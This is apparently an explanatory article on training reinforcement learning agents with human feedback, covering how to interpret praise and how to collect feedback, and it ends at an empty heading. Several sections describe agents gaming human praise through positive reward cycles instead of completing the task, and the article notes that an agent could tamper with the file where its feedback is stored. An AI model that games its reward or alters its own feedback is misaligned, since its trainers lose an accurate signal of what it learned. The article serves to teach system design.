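# Training reinforcement learning agents with human feedback that does not act on their environment

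## What it means for feedback to stay outside the agent's environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying things and receiving a score. Whatever the agent acts on, real or simulated, is its environment. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the score. For many tasks nobody can write a good rule, and for others the agent would need thousands of harmful failures before it learned anything from the score. Researchers have therefore let people supply some or all of the feedback. A person, the trainer, watches the agent and presses a button for "good" or "bad", names a better move, or comments in words.

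Informally, human feedback is non-physical if it changes what the agent learns but does not directly change the agent's environment.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

Suppose a small robot has to carry a cup of coffee from a hall to a desk. It can go straight over a rug, which is quick, or turn left into a corridor, which is slower but safe. A *state*, s, describes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. This example has four states: in the hall, in the corridor, coffee delivered, and coffee spilled. The last two end the run. An *action*, a, is a choice open to the agent in a state. In the hall, the robot can choose "left" or "straight"; in the corridor, it can only go on.

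The *transition function*, T(s′|s,a), gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Going straight ends in a delivery with probability 0.8 and, because the rug slips, in a spill with probability 0.2. Turning left always leads to the corridor, which always leads to the desk. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. A problem with this structure is a Markov decision process.

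The *reward* is a number that comes with each transition, such as +10 for a delivery, −10 for a spill or 0 for entering the corridor. A task reward is one that a programmer has written, as opposed to a signal from a person. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count; a reward that arrives one step later is worth γ times as much. The *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a robot that has learned nothing might choose between two actions in the hall with equal probability.

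The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, write it as a sum over the possible next states:

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

R is the reward. V(s), the value of a state, is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions, weighted by how often the policy picks each. With γ at 0.9, going straight has a Q-value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and turning left has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so V(hall) is 7.5 for the coin-tossing robot. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s,a) minus V(s), which is +1.5 for turning left and −1.5 for going straight.

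The discount factor can reverse the choice. A myopic agent, with γ at 0, counts only the immediate reward, so it assigns turning left a value of zero and prefers the rug. An agent prefers turning left only when γ exceeds 0.6. The advantage of turning left depends on the policy. If the robot starts turning left nine times in ten, V(hall) rises to 8.7 and the advantage shrinks to +0.3, even though the corridor's value is unchanged.

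### The definition

A trainer now sees the robot's state and action and gives a signal h, such as −1 for "bad". The feedback is non-physical if two conditions hold. First, the next state follows the transition function T(s′|s,a), which does not depend on any present or past signal. Second, h changes the agent's later behaviour only by changing its policy.

Papers in the field usually keep feedback outside the agent's environment without discussing it. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), for example, the transition function determines the next state, and a human observer separately evaluates the action.

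A signal that satisfies both conditions can still greatly reduce how often the robot spills the coffee. Suppose the trainer presses "bad" when the robot goes straight across the rug, and after a few rounds the learning algorithm has cut the probability of going straight from 0.5 to 0.1. Spills fall from 10% of runs to 2%. The rug is as slippery as before, and a robot that crosses it still spills the coffee one time in five.

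The first condition is about causation, not correlation. A trainer who waits for the outcome will press "bad" mostly after spills, so anyone reading the log could guess the spills from the button presses, even though the presses did not cause them. The condition depends on whether something different would have happened to the coffee if the trainer had pressed another button or none.

Feedback on recorded behaviour clearly stays outside the agent's environment, because a trainer who scores a video of a past run cannot change what happened in it. A lot of feedback in practice can be given this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the system learns its reward from people, reward learning can run fully asynchronously from policy training.

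### Which signals fit

| Signal from the trainer | Changes the next state, given the robot's action? | Changes behaviour with learning switched off? | Non-physical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" button | No | No | Yes |
| Complaint typed into a form after the run | No | No | Yes |
| Spoken "more to the left", which reaches only the learning algorithm | No | No | Yes |
| The same words, which the robot also hears as an observation | Only the record of what it heard | Possibly | Borderline |
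| Push on the robot's arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Takeover of the controls | Depends on what counts as the action | Yes | No |
| Stop button | Yes | Yes | No |

A button is the standard example of feedback that stays outside the agent's environment, and *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes a clear early case. In the experiment, 18 people trained Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. They used the mouse to send positive or negative messages of adjustable size. They could not tell Sophie which action to take or perform any action themselves, and sending a message did not pause the game.

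A push on the robot's arm acts on the environment, because it changes where the arm ends up even though the motors receive the same command. The push may well be informative, and a system can record and learn from it. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) class physically moving a robot arm as demonstration, in which the person performs the task. In evaluative feedback, as they describe it, the person only watches and judges.

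Takeovers are harder to classify. Suppose the robot selects "straight" and the trainer grabs the joystick and steers left. If a is the action the robot selected, the next state depends on the trainer. If a is the command the wheels carried out, T is unchanged, because turning left leads to the corridor whoever steers. On either reading, a takeover fails the second condition, because the trainer changes the robot's behaviour immediately without changing its policy. It therefore does not count as non-physical feedback, although a recording of it is useful training data.

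A stop button also changes the next state, since it halts the robot, but this effect is easy to separate from the preference that the press reveals. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a correction as a preference for the corrected run, and an emergency stop as a preference for the halted run over the robot's own. The learning algorithm can use that preference whether or not the robot actually stops. If the trainer presses "stop here" while watching a recording, the press only expresses a preference, so the signal fits the definition.

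A spoken suggestion such as "more to the left" is ordinary non-physical feedback if the microphone passes it only to the learning algorithm. But many robots also take in speech as part of what they observe. The state then includes what the robot has just heard, so by the letter of the definition the next state depends on h, even though the rug and the cup have not moved. One could try to satisfy the first condition by splitting the state into a physical part, which the words do not affect, and a message part, which they do. The second condition may still fail, because a robot whose policy already responds to speech will turn left at once without having learned anything. In that case the words are an instruction. Similarly, a typed complaint is feedback when someone processes it after the run, but in a chat window it is also the next thing the agent reads.

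A builder can test whether feedback stays outside the agent's environment by switching learning off and still sending the feedback signal. If the agent's behaviour changes, the signal is affecting it in some way other than through learning, and attributing every improvement in an experiment to learning will overstate what the agent has learned.

### Evaluation, correction and commentary

Non-physical feedback comes in three forms. An *evaluation* rates how good a behaviour was, as with a button press, a score or the word "good". It can also be a judgement that one recorded run was better than another. A *correction* specifies what the agent should have done instead, such as "left, not straight". *Commentary* is feedback in ordinary language, and it may serve several purposes at once. For example, "You nearly lost the cup; use the corridor, that rug slips" evaluates, corrects and explains.

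The forms of feedback differ in how much information they carry and how much they demand of the trainer. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish evaluative advice, which judges the last action, from informative advice, which suggests the next one. They note that a yes-or-no evaluation provides one bit of information, while naming one of n actions provides log₂ n bits, or three bits when there are eight actions. In the coffee example, both kinds of advice provide the same information, because the hall has only two ways out and "bad" after going straight already implies "left". With eight exits, "bad" would rule out one and leave seven.

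Evaluation requires less of the trainer than demonstration or advice does. Someone who could never fly a helicopter, even in simulation, can often tell whether the agent is flying it well. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, make this argument for simple positive and negative signals, and add that a trainer may know that the agent did badly without knowing why. They also had a technical reason to avoid language, because many systems that took advice at the time required the person to write it in a scripting or programming language. Modern language models have removed much of that obstacle, but language is still ambiguous. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a versatile kind of feedback that is open to different interpretations.

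The form of a signal also does not determine what the trainer means by it. In Sophie's kitchen, people could attach a message to a particular object. Fifteen of the 18 praised the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently to tell Sophie what to pick up next. The algorithm treated the message as a reward for what had just happened.

### Where the idea came from

This kind of feedback was modelled on animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner developed "shaping", in which a trainer reinforces successively better approximations of the desired behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues call animal training an existence proof that simple signals can teach complex behaviour, citing animals that guide blind people or locate mines in the ocean.

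A dog treat is an imperfect example of non-physical feedback, though, because food makes the dog less hungry. A clicker is a closer example. *Social learning in dog training* (2015) describes the click in clicker training as a conditioned reinforcement and food as the primary one. Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) adapted the method to teach AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot, unusual behaviours and sequences of actions.

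In *Cobot* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put a chat agent into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, where it learned from users' "reward" and "punish" commands. Cobot had nine possible actions, including staying silent, changing the subject and introducing two users to each other. Over five months it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Most gave very few, but one gave 594, and Cobot's policy for that user ended up choosing a favourite word game, the "roll call", with probability 0.99.

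Cobot was also a borderline case under this definition. The researchers counted everyday verbs such as "hug" and "spank" as weaker forms of reward and punishment. Cobot's state included how often each user acted in the room and which groups of common verbs the user had recently used. A hug could therefore be both feedback and part of the state Cobot was responding to.

Sophie's kitchen followed in 2006. In a companion paper, also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the simulated robot to take guidance about future actions as well as rewards for past ones, and a second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning. Knox and Stone then dropped the task reward, so that the trainer alone determined what counted as good behaviour. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), predicts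 the trainer's evaluation of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. The success of RLHF in tuning language models has since made choosing between two outputs the dominant kind of evaluation. Metz and colleagues observe that people now often use "RLHF" to mean only learning from preferences.

### The separation is an assumption

Designers assume that the trainer's signal does not affect the environment, although it could. The environment must still affect the signal, because feedback unrelated to what the robot did would be useless for teaching. The agent's behaviour also affects the trainer over time. Cobot's two most dedicated trainers gave feedback less often as Cobot learned what they liked, and Metz and colleagues accordingly include the person's knowledge and exhaustion among the conditions on which feedback depends.

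Whether feedback stays outside the environment also depends on how it is recorded. The trainer sees the robot on a screen and presses a button, and a computer writes the press to a file. If the agent's actions can reach that computer, the file is part of the environment, T depends on h, and the agent may be able to affect its own feedback. The assumption that T does not depend on h is safe enough for a coffee robot whose trainer holds a button wired to a separate machine, but someone has to check it for a software agent that runs commands on the machine where its scores are stored.

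## Deciding whether praise is a reward or a comment on the action

A trainer sees the coffee robot turn left into the corridor and presses "good", and the program stores +1. The trainer has not said whether that number is a reward or a comment on the action, so the designer has to decide. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) counts this among the main challenges of learning from evaluation, since the interpretation determines how the feedback changes the policy. If the designer chooses wrongly, the agent may become very good at collecting praise without ever delivering the coffee.

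### Five readings of "+1"

The most direct way to read +1 is as a *reward*, the same kind of thing as the programmed +10 for a delivery. The agent should then look for the behaviour that collects the most praise over time, with later praise discounted by γ. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 system that worked this way, counting a press as +0.5 or −0.5 and no press as 0. It learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones when the feedback became inconsistent.

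But a trainer who knows the building praises the left turn because it leads safely to the desk. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects, says that a person's evaluation, unlike ordinary reward, already takes an action's long-term consequences into account. On that view, +1 is an *action value*, and the agent should take the action with the highest predicted evaluation, as TAMER does, without adding anything to it. *APPLE* (2021), which applies a similar idea to the settings of a robot's navigation system, describes this value as the future reward to expect if the agent behaves from then on as the person wants.

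If +1 is an *advantage*, it means "better than what you usually do here", and the agent should make the action more probable. The right amount of praise then shrinks as the action becomes a habit. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is based on this interpretation. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a variant that compares the action with the best one the agent currently knows. "Good" then means a difference of zero and "bad" a negative difference, so no action can score above zero.

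A designer can also treat praise as a *label* that marks the action as right, and ignore its magnitude. Trainers make mistakes, so methods that use labels assume some probability that each label is correct. If trainers never made mistakes, the agent could adopt every action marked right and drop every action marked wrong.

Finally, +1 can be *evidence about a hidden goal*. The trainer has some target behaviour in mind, and the agent works out which targets would make this pattern of praise likely. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, write this as Bayesian inference:

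P(target | feedback) ∝ P(target) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, target)

Here fᵢ is the feedback on action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and the product runs over every action the trainer has judged so far. In their version, praise of +0.5 is about 2.7 times as likely when the action matches the target as when it doesn't, and the strongest praise, +1, is about 7.4 times as likely. Silence is equally likely either way, so the agent learns nothing from it.

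Treating praise as a reward or as a label on the action leads to the same behaviour when the agent makes a single choice, such as which of several levers to press, but can lead to different behaviour over a sequence of actions.

### What people meant when they praised a dog

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) used such a sequence to find out whether people mean praise as a reward or as a comment on the action. Participants trained virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each dog starts in the bottom left corner and should reach a house in the top right in four moves, going up the left edge and then along the top. It should stay out of the garden, which covers the other four tiles.

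In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog, covering every possible move on the grid. The scale ran from −1 for a mild shock, through −0.5 for a scolding and +0.5 for praise, to +1 for a few treats. The researchers added up each person's feedback for a six-move loop: up, up, right, down into the garden, down, and left back to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with a mean of +1.20. A loop that returns to its start with net praise is a *positive reward cycle*. A dog that treated praise as a reward could repeat the loop indefinitely and never enter the house.

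People might give less praise when they watch one dog improve, so the second experiment had 37 people train a single dog over eight days, although its behavior was scripted. The dog got better over the first five days, walked the path perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and took the six-move loop on the eighth. Of the participants, 24 still gave the loop net praise, and the mean was +0.67.

Most participants thought that dogs take future praise into account. In the first experiment, 35 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. A dog gets this sequence of scoldings and praises if it turns away from the house at the last moment and goes round again.

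Ho and colleagues sorted the 39 people by their patterns of feedback and found two groups of 17. One group praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other did what the researchers call "state training", praising a dog for being on a permitted tile even when it was walking along the path away from the house. Twelve of these 17 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so most of them had understood the task. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or expected the dog to grasp the difference between path and garden. Only one person in the whole experiment gave feedback suited to a dog that maximises reward.

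### How much the loop is worth

Suppose that every praise is +0.5 and every scolding −0.5, and that the designer has read them as rewards. Walking to the house earns four praises and ends the run, which is worth 0.5 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³). The six-move loop earns praise, praise, praise, scolding, scolding, praise. Repeated for ever, it is worth

0.5 × (1 + γ + γ² − γ³ − γ⁴ + γ⁵) / (1 − γ⁶)

The table compares these with three other behaviours. In the four-move loop, the dog takes one step up the path and then circles through the centre tile, earning praise, praise, scolding and praise on each lap.

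| Behaviour | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the house, where the run ends | 1.48 | 1.72 | 1.85 |
| Six-move loop for ever | 1.25 | 2.04 | 3.69 |
| Four-move loop for ever | 1.63 | 2.88 | 5.38 |
| Pace up and down the path, if the trainer praises every step on it | 2.50 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Walk to the house, return to the start, and repeat for ever | 2.50 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

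The six-move loop beats the walk home when γ is above about 0.87. Below that, the later praise is discounted too heavily to make up for the two earlier scoldings. The four-move loop, which contains only one scolding, beats the walk home when γ is above about 0.74.

The outcome depends on the dog's choice at the tile beside the house, where it can enter the house for one last praise or step into the garden. If the numbers are action values, the dog enters the house because +0.5 is higher than −0.5. If they are labels, it also enters, because they mark entering the house as right and stepping into the garden as wrong. The same feedback therefore teaches the task under both of these readings, but not if the numbers are rewards.

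State training is harder to handle. If every step on the path earns +0.5, pacing back and forth earns more than going home at any discount factor above zero. Treating the scores as action values does not solve this either, because steps towards the house and away from it get the same score.

### Whether people adapt to a dog that exploits them

A scripted dog cannot respond to its trainer, so these experiments could not test whether people would change their feedback if a dog started to exploit it. In the 2019 follow-up, Ho and colleagues ran three versions of a live experiment with 180 people each, two with virtual dogs and one with a virtual child. Each person spent ten simulated days training one of six learning algorithms. Four maximised reward, and two treated feedback as evidence about a target policy.

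People taught all six algorithms to stay on the path, but had much more success teaching the whole task to the two that inferred a target. The reward-maximisers tended to go in circles to collect praise, and people did not respond by cutting the praise for intermediate steps. The reward-maximisers could learn the task from other feedback. Simulated trainers taught it to all six algorithms by giving a large reward at the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden, but the human participants did not teach that way.

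The follow-up also dealt with a possible flaw in the original scale, which mixed physical treatment with words. Forty new participants used shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 used only scolding and praise. Positive reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

When a scripted dog performed perfectly for seven straight days, net praise for the six-move loop fell to +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. People do slowly stop praising a learner that performs well, though smaller loops may still have had positive net praise. The participants were online workers training cartoon characters on a single small grid. The evidence is strong that untrained people praise individual steps by default, but much weaker on what experienced trainers would do once told how the algorithm works.

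*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) explains why it makes sense for people to treat praise as a comment on the action by default. If praise is a reward, the teacher has to stop the learner from repeating a loop to collect more of it, and each new reward for a step forward may require extra punishments elsewhere. It is easier to tell the learner how good an action is. A learner that takes praise as a comment also keeps the behaviour after the teacher leaves, whereas one that only wants the praise should lose interest when it stops. Similarly, an agent that keeps learning after its trainer leaves, and counts silence as a reward of 0, may unlearn what it was taught.

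Research on punishment between people suggests the same. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that sends a message without imposing a loss to work as well as one that imposes a loss. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that predictions of a punished person's future behaviour depended on the message that person believed they had received, even when the belief was mistaken. Both studies measured what people expect punishment to do, which is what matters for how a trainer uses a button, but neither involved training machines.

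### What the discount factor can and cannot fix

A designer can also keep the reward reading and lower γ until the loops are no longer worthwhile. Knox and Stone (2014) noticed in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that earlier researchers had done this without remarking on it. With programmed rewards, γ is rarely below 0.9. Systems that learned from people had used 0.7 (Cobot), 0.75 (Sophie's kitchen and one other), 0.9 (two systems) and 0.99. Even the 0.99 was low in practice, because that system took a step every 5 milliseconds, so praise one second away counted for only 13% of its value. TAMER used 0, which makes the reward reading and the action-value reading the same because later praise counts for nothing.

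Knox and Stone distinguish the task objective, what the trainer wants done, from the learning objective, the quantity the algorithm maximises. Their six experiments test which learning objectives lead to good performance on the task.

The first experiment used a standard simulated problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Using models of 19 trainers' feedback from earlier TAMER sessions, an agent maximised the predicted praise at 15 discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, the car failed to reach the top within 400 steps under all 19 models, which was the worst possible result. At 0.99, it failed under 18 of them. Yet under every model, the agent received more predicted praise per run at 1 than at 0.

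Those trainers had been teaching a myopic agent, which may have shaped their feedback. In the second experiment, people therefore trained a live agent to cross a 30-cell maze, with γ set at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as γ rose. Each group had only seven to ten people, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). The feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers contained positive reward cycles, including half of those who punished more than they praised. Some trainers noticed a problem. One, whose agent had γ set at 0.9, reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

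Knox and Stone reject telling trainers to use only punishment, although this would stop an agent from gaining reward by repeating a loop, because it relies on every way of ending a run being a success. If the maze also contained a pit that ended the run, an agent that received only punishment would head for the pit whenever it was closer than the goal.

In the third experiment, they changed the task instead. The earlier mazes were *episodic*, meaning that reaching the goal ended the run and the praise. The new task was *continuing*, so an agent that reached the goal went straight back to the start and kept collecting praise. The last row of the dog table shows why this helps. Walking home becomes a loop, worth 5.00 at a discount factor of 0.9 against 2.04 for the six-move loop. (It only ties with pacing, so the change would not help a dog given state training.) With 107 trainers, success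 no longer depended on the discount factor as long as γ was below 1, and 0.99 had the highest rate of full success.

The myopic agents in this experiment also adapted less well when the environment changed. Knox and Stone blocked the best route near the goal and tested the successfully trained agents again. Nine of the 19 trained with γ at 0.99 found another route, but none of those trained with γ below 0.9 did. The far-sighted agents had learned something about where the goal was, while the myopic ones had learned only which move to make in each cell, so a trainer would have to teach them the detour step by step. In a second test, 18 of the 19 far-sighted agents reached the goal from all ten cells off the usual route, although they may have visited more of those cells during training.

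The remaining experiments show where a continuing task is not enough. The successful agent had recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a large task. In the fourth experiment, Knox and Stone replaced this with a common kind of planner that mostly updates states near the agent's current position. The average time to reach the goal for the first time rose from 93 steps to 272, and making the task continuing no longer clearly helped. In their explanation, the agent stays where it is because praise raises the value of familiar cells, while unvisited cells start at 0.

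The fifth experiment used the car again, but with a continuing task. This saved up to 153 steps per run compared with the episodic version, but performance still fell steadily once γ rose above 0.7. The sixth added a pit to the maze. The thorough planner again did best in the continuing version, but it did worse than the weaker planner in the episodic version, probably because the weaker one often failed to find the loops. Ho and colleagues found something similar in their follow-up, where algorithms that planned ahead were harder to teach the whole task than those that learned by trial and error. A better optimiser can therefore make the outcome worse if the designer has misread the feedback.

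An agent that learns to maximize long-term praise also plans using a model of the trainer that is still changing. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, says it is still unresolved how the speed at which such a reward signal adapts relates to how stably the agent learns.

### Choosing a reading

Knox and Stone recommend that an agent which might have to reach a goal either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing, and they prefer myopic learning for practical applications. A designer can be more specific after watching how the trainer gives feedback. Before training starts, the designer can show the trainer single moves in random order, including some that lead backwards, and add up the feedback for the moves that form each short loop. The designer can repeat a few of the moves once the agent has improved.

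| What the trainer does | How to read the signal |
|---|---|
| Rewards only the finished result, and no loop has net praise | Reward, with a high discount factor |
| Praises correct steps, with scores that stay much the same as the agent improves | Action value, with the discount factor at 0 |
| Praises a step less once the agent does it routinely | Advantage |
| Gives a plain "right" or "wrong" and sometimes slips | Label, with an assumed error rate |
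| Has one of a limited number of goals the designer can list, and the agent will face new situations | Evidence about the goal |
| Gives the same praise to steps towards and away from the goal | None yet: ask the trainer which of the two steps is better |

If there is no time for the check, treating feedback as an action value is a better default than treating it as a reward. It suits the 17 of Ho and colleagues' 39 participants who praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while only one participant gave feedback suited to a dog that maximises reward. It does not suit the 17 who did state training, but such a trainer can fix this by scoring a step away from the house lower than a step towards it, without checking every loop for net praise.

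## Collecting feedback that an agent can learn from

A designer may interpret "+1" correctly and still train the agent badly if the trainer pressed the wrong button, pressed it too late or had stopped paying attention. The choice of trainer, screen, scale and instructions affects how often trainers make these mistakes.

### Who gives the feedback

A trainer must be able to tell good behaviour from bad, but knowing the best strategy is not enough. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, compared 26 volunteers with a simulated trainer by having them all judge the same recorded Pac-Man moves as correct or bad. The simulated trainer knew one strategy that always won, so it praised moves that matched that strategy and criticised most others.

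On one board, an agent with no trainer averaged 354 points over 1,000 games of learning. The simulated trainer's feedback raised this to 372, and the volunteers' feedback raised it to 413. The simulated trainer had criticised good moves that belonged to other winning strategies, whereas people accepted several ways to win. A human expert who insists on one method could make the same mistake.

The volunteers had also played the game for five minutes and judged a practice video before the researchers used any of their feedback.

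### What the trainer sees, and for how long

Cederborg and colleagues paused Pac-Man after each move to give people time to judge the move. Bignold and colleagues gave trainers only about half a second per step in the hill-climbing car problem that Knox and Stone also used. Ten people judged the car's last action, and ten suggested its next one. The suggestions were correct almost twice as often as the evaluations. The people making suggestions also gave feedback on more than twice as many steps, although the difference in the share of available steps they used could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

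Bignold and colleagues think that lateness explains much of the gap in accuracy. The right direction for the car is usually the same from one step to the next, so a late "left" is still good advice. A late "bad" may land on a different action, because an untrained agent keeps changing what it does. (Learning algorithms can partly correct for reaction delay.)

The experiment favoured suggestions in other ways. The researchers told everyone the winning strategy, and there were only two directions to suggest. The car also carried out each suggestion immediately, so the suggestions were commands rather than non-physical feedback. Seeing the car respond may have kept trainers interested. Corrections that go only to the learning algorithm might not hold people's attention as well.

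### How people praise, and when they stop

In Sophie's kitchen, the 2006 experiment with a simulated robot, 69.8% of the average trainer's messages were positive. Most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong, so they were not simply responding to her improvement, as Thomaz and colleagues had first suspected. Some trainers said they expected her to learn better from praise. Others may have given up on criticism because it had no visible effect. Bignold and colleagues found a similar average of 66%, and all ten of their evaluators praised more than they criticised.

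Net praise harms an agent that maximises reward. If a trainer praises most moves whatever their quality, "good" is also weaker evidence than "bad". Cederborg and colleagues cite an earlier finding that giving people a separate button for encouragement made them less likely to use the evaluation button to encourage the agent.

Trainers also adjust to what they think the agent is doing. Many of Sophie's trainers tried attaching messages to objects, but stopped when it made no difference. Feedback became more frequent over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to lose interest. Trainers averaged 0.77 messages per action over the whole session. In interviews, they said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie did not react immediately.

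That enthusiasm may not last. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum spent up to 15 minutes training TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario. Their feedback rose early on and then fell sharply. Sophie's trainers may have differed because they could stop when they liked and their pay depended on how well she baked the cake.

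Asking trainers more often is a poor remedy when feedback slows. Bignold and colleagues describe earlier studies in which frequent questions bored and frustrated trainers, some of whom said that they "turn their brain off". In an experiment that Li and colleagues recount, researchers lowered the quality of the agent's behaviour whenever feedback slowed, and they got more feedback but a worse agent. Visitors at the museum who saw a leaderboard ranking their agent against those of friends and relatives trained better agents, though they did not give significantly more feedback.

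### Two buttons or a score out of ten

A score can express how good an action was, but people may use the scale inconsistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this with 90 online workers. They all watched 200 three-second clips, each showing one action by a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half the workers rated the actions "good" or "bad", and half scored them from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred.

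People who used two buttons gave the same answer to the same clip 76.3% of the time. People who gave scores repeated the exact number 25.2% of the time and came within two points 77.7% of the time. Agreement by chance is less likely with the two-point allowance than with buttons, since two random scores spread evenly over the scale would be that close 40% of the time, while two random button presses would agree 50% of the time.

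Scores drifted more than button presses. After correction for multiple tests, 27 of the 45 scorers gave significantly different feedback the second time, compared with 15 of the 45 button-pressers. Scorers also differed more from one another, so a 6 from one person may not mean the same as a 6 from another. Both groups averaged just under half an hour, so scoring took no noticeable extra time.

To deal with these differences, Yu and colleagues developed STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), which rescales one trainer's scores as they arrive:

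1. It sorts the first 20 scores into a positive pile, for those above the trainer's average, and a negative pile for the rest.
2. It adds each new score to whichever pile makes the two piles more different. The measure of difference is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the scores in one pile would have to move, on average, to match the other.
3. It gives the score a weight. A score on the far side of its pile's average, away from the other pile, counts for more than one that lies between the piles.
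4. If the new score could plausibly belong to either pile, it moves the lowest positive score to the negative pile and the highest negative score to the positive pile, unless the new score is itself one of these.

The agent then learns from the positive or negative label multiplied by the weight. Suppose a strict trainer gives bad moves 1 or 2 and good moves 4 or 5. A rule that counts only scores above 5 as praise would treat every move as bad. STEADY would label the 4s and 5s positive and give a 5 more weight than a 4.

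Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. The return for each run could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on scores rescaled with STEADY averaged 4.22 points more than agents trained on button presses and 5.12 more than agents trained on raw scores with 5 subtracted. Since raw scores did slightly worse than buttons, the benefit came from the rescaling, and a designer who does not plan to rescale scores for each trainer might as well use two buttons.

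The trainers scored recordings of a partly trained robot, not the agent that was learning from them. The experiment therefore does not show whether STEADY would still work if a trainer became stricter as the agent improved.

### What silence means

Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of the moves. To find out what this silence meant, the researchers first had everyone judge two videos with no instruction about silence. Then they told 13 people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that Pac-Man would take it to mean it could have done better, and had everyone judge mirror images of the same videos.

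On the board where uninstructed feedback had led to an average of 413 points, feedback from people who believed that silence meant "good" led to only 371, about the same as the simulated trainer's. Feedback from those who believed that it meant "bad" led to 410. Both groups had already judged the original videos, so tiredness alone does not explain the drop to 371. The instructions also affected when people pressed the buttons. The first group was supposed to press "correct" only when sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, which may have removed a lot of useful praise.

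The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Treating it as "good" worked better than treating it as "bad", even with feedback from people who had been told that silence meant "bad". But the videos showed much better play than random moves, and the agent learned more when every move was labeled good than when every move was labeled bad. The result may therefore be due more to the quality of play in the videos than to how the trainers used silence. If an untrained agent mostly makes mistakes, treating silence as praise could reinforce them.

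It is safer to treat silence as missing information until a pilot shows otherwise, and to give trainers a "can't tell" button so that the designer can distinguish those who are unsure from those who have looked away.

### Reading faces

A camera might capture a trainer's reactions without requiring them to press buttons. Li and colleagues filmed the museum visitors, 498 of whom provided usable data. They told some visitors that their facial expressions would help train the agent, although it learned only from key presses. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict whether each key press was positive or negative from the two seconds of video around it. They tested the network only on people whose videos were not in its training data.

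| What visitors had | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% | 34% |
| Keys, and told that their faces counted | 70% | 30% |
| Keys and a leaderboard | 73% | 27% |
| All three | 78% | 22% |

Random guessing was right about half the time. Li and colleagues then replaced the recorded key presses with the predictions and trained agents again. In the first three conditions, the agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the last condition, the agents reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the true positive and negative presses.

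The network did best when people were competing and deliberately exaggerating their expressions, so the most accurate feedback took effort. It also made predictions only when a key press had shown that the trainer was reacting to the agent. A system without keys would have to work out whether a smile was a reaction to the agent.

### Reading brain signals

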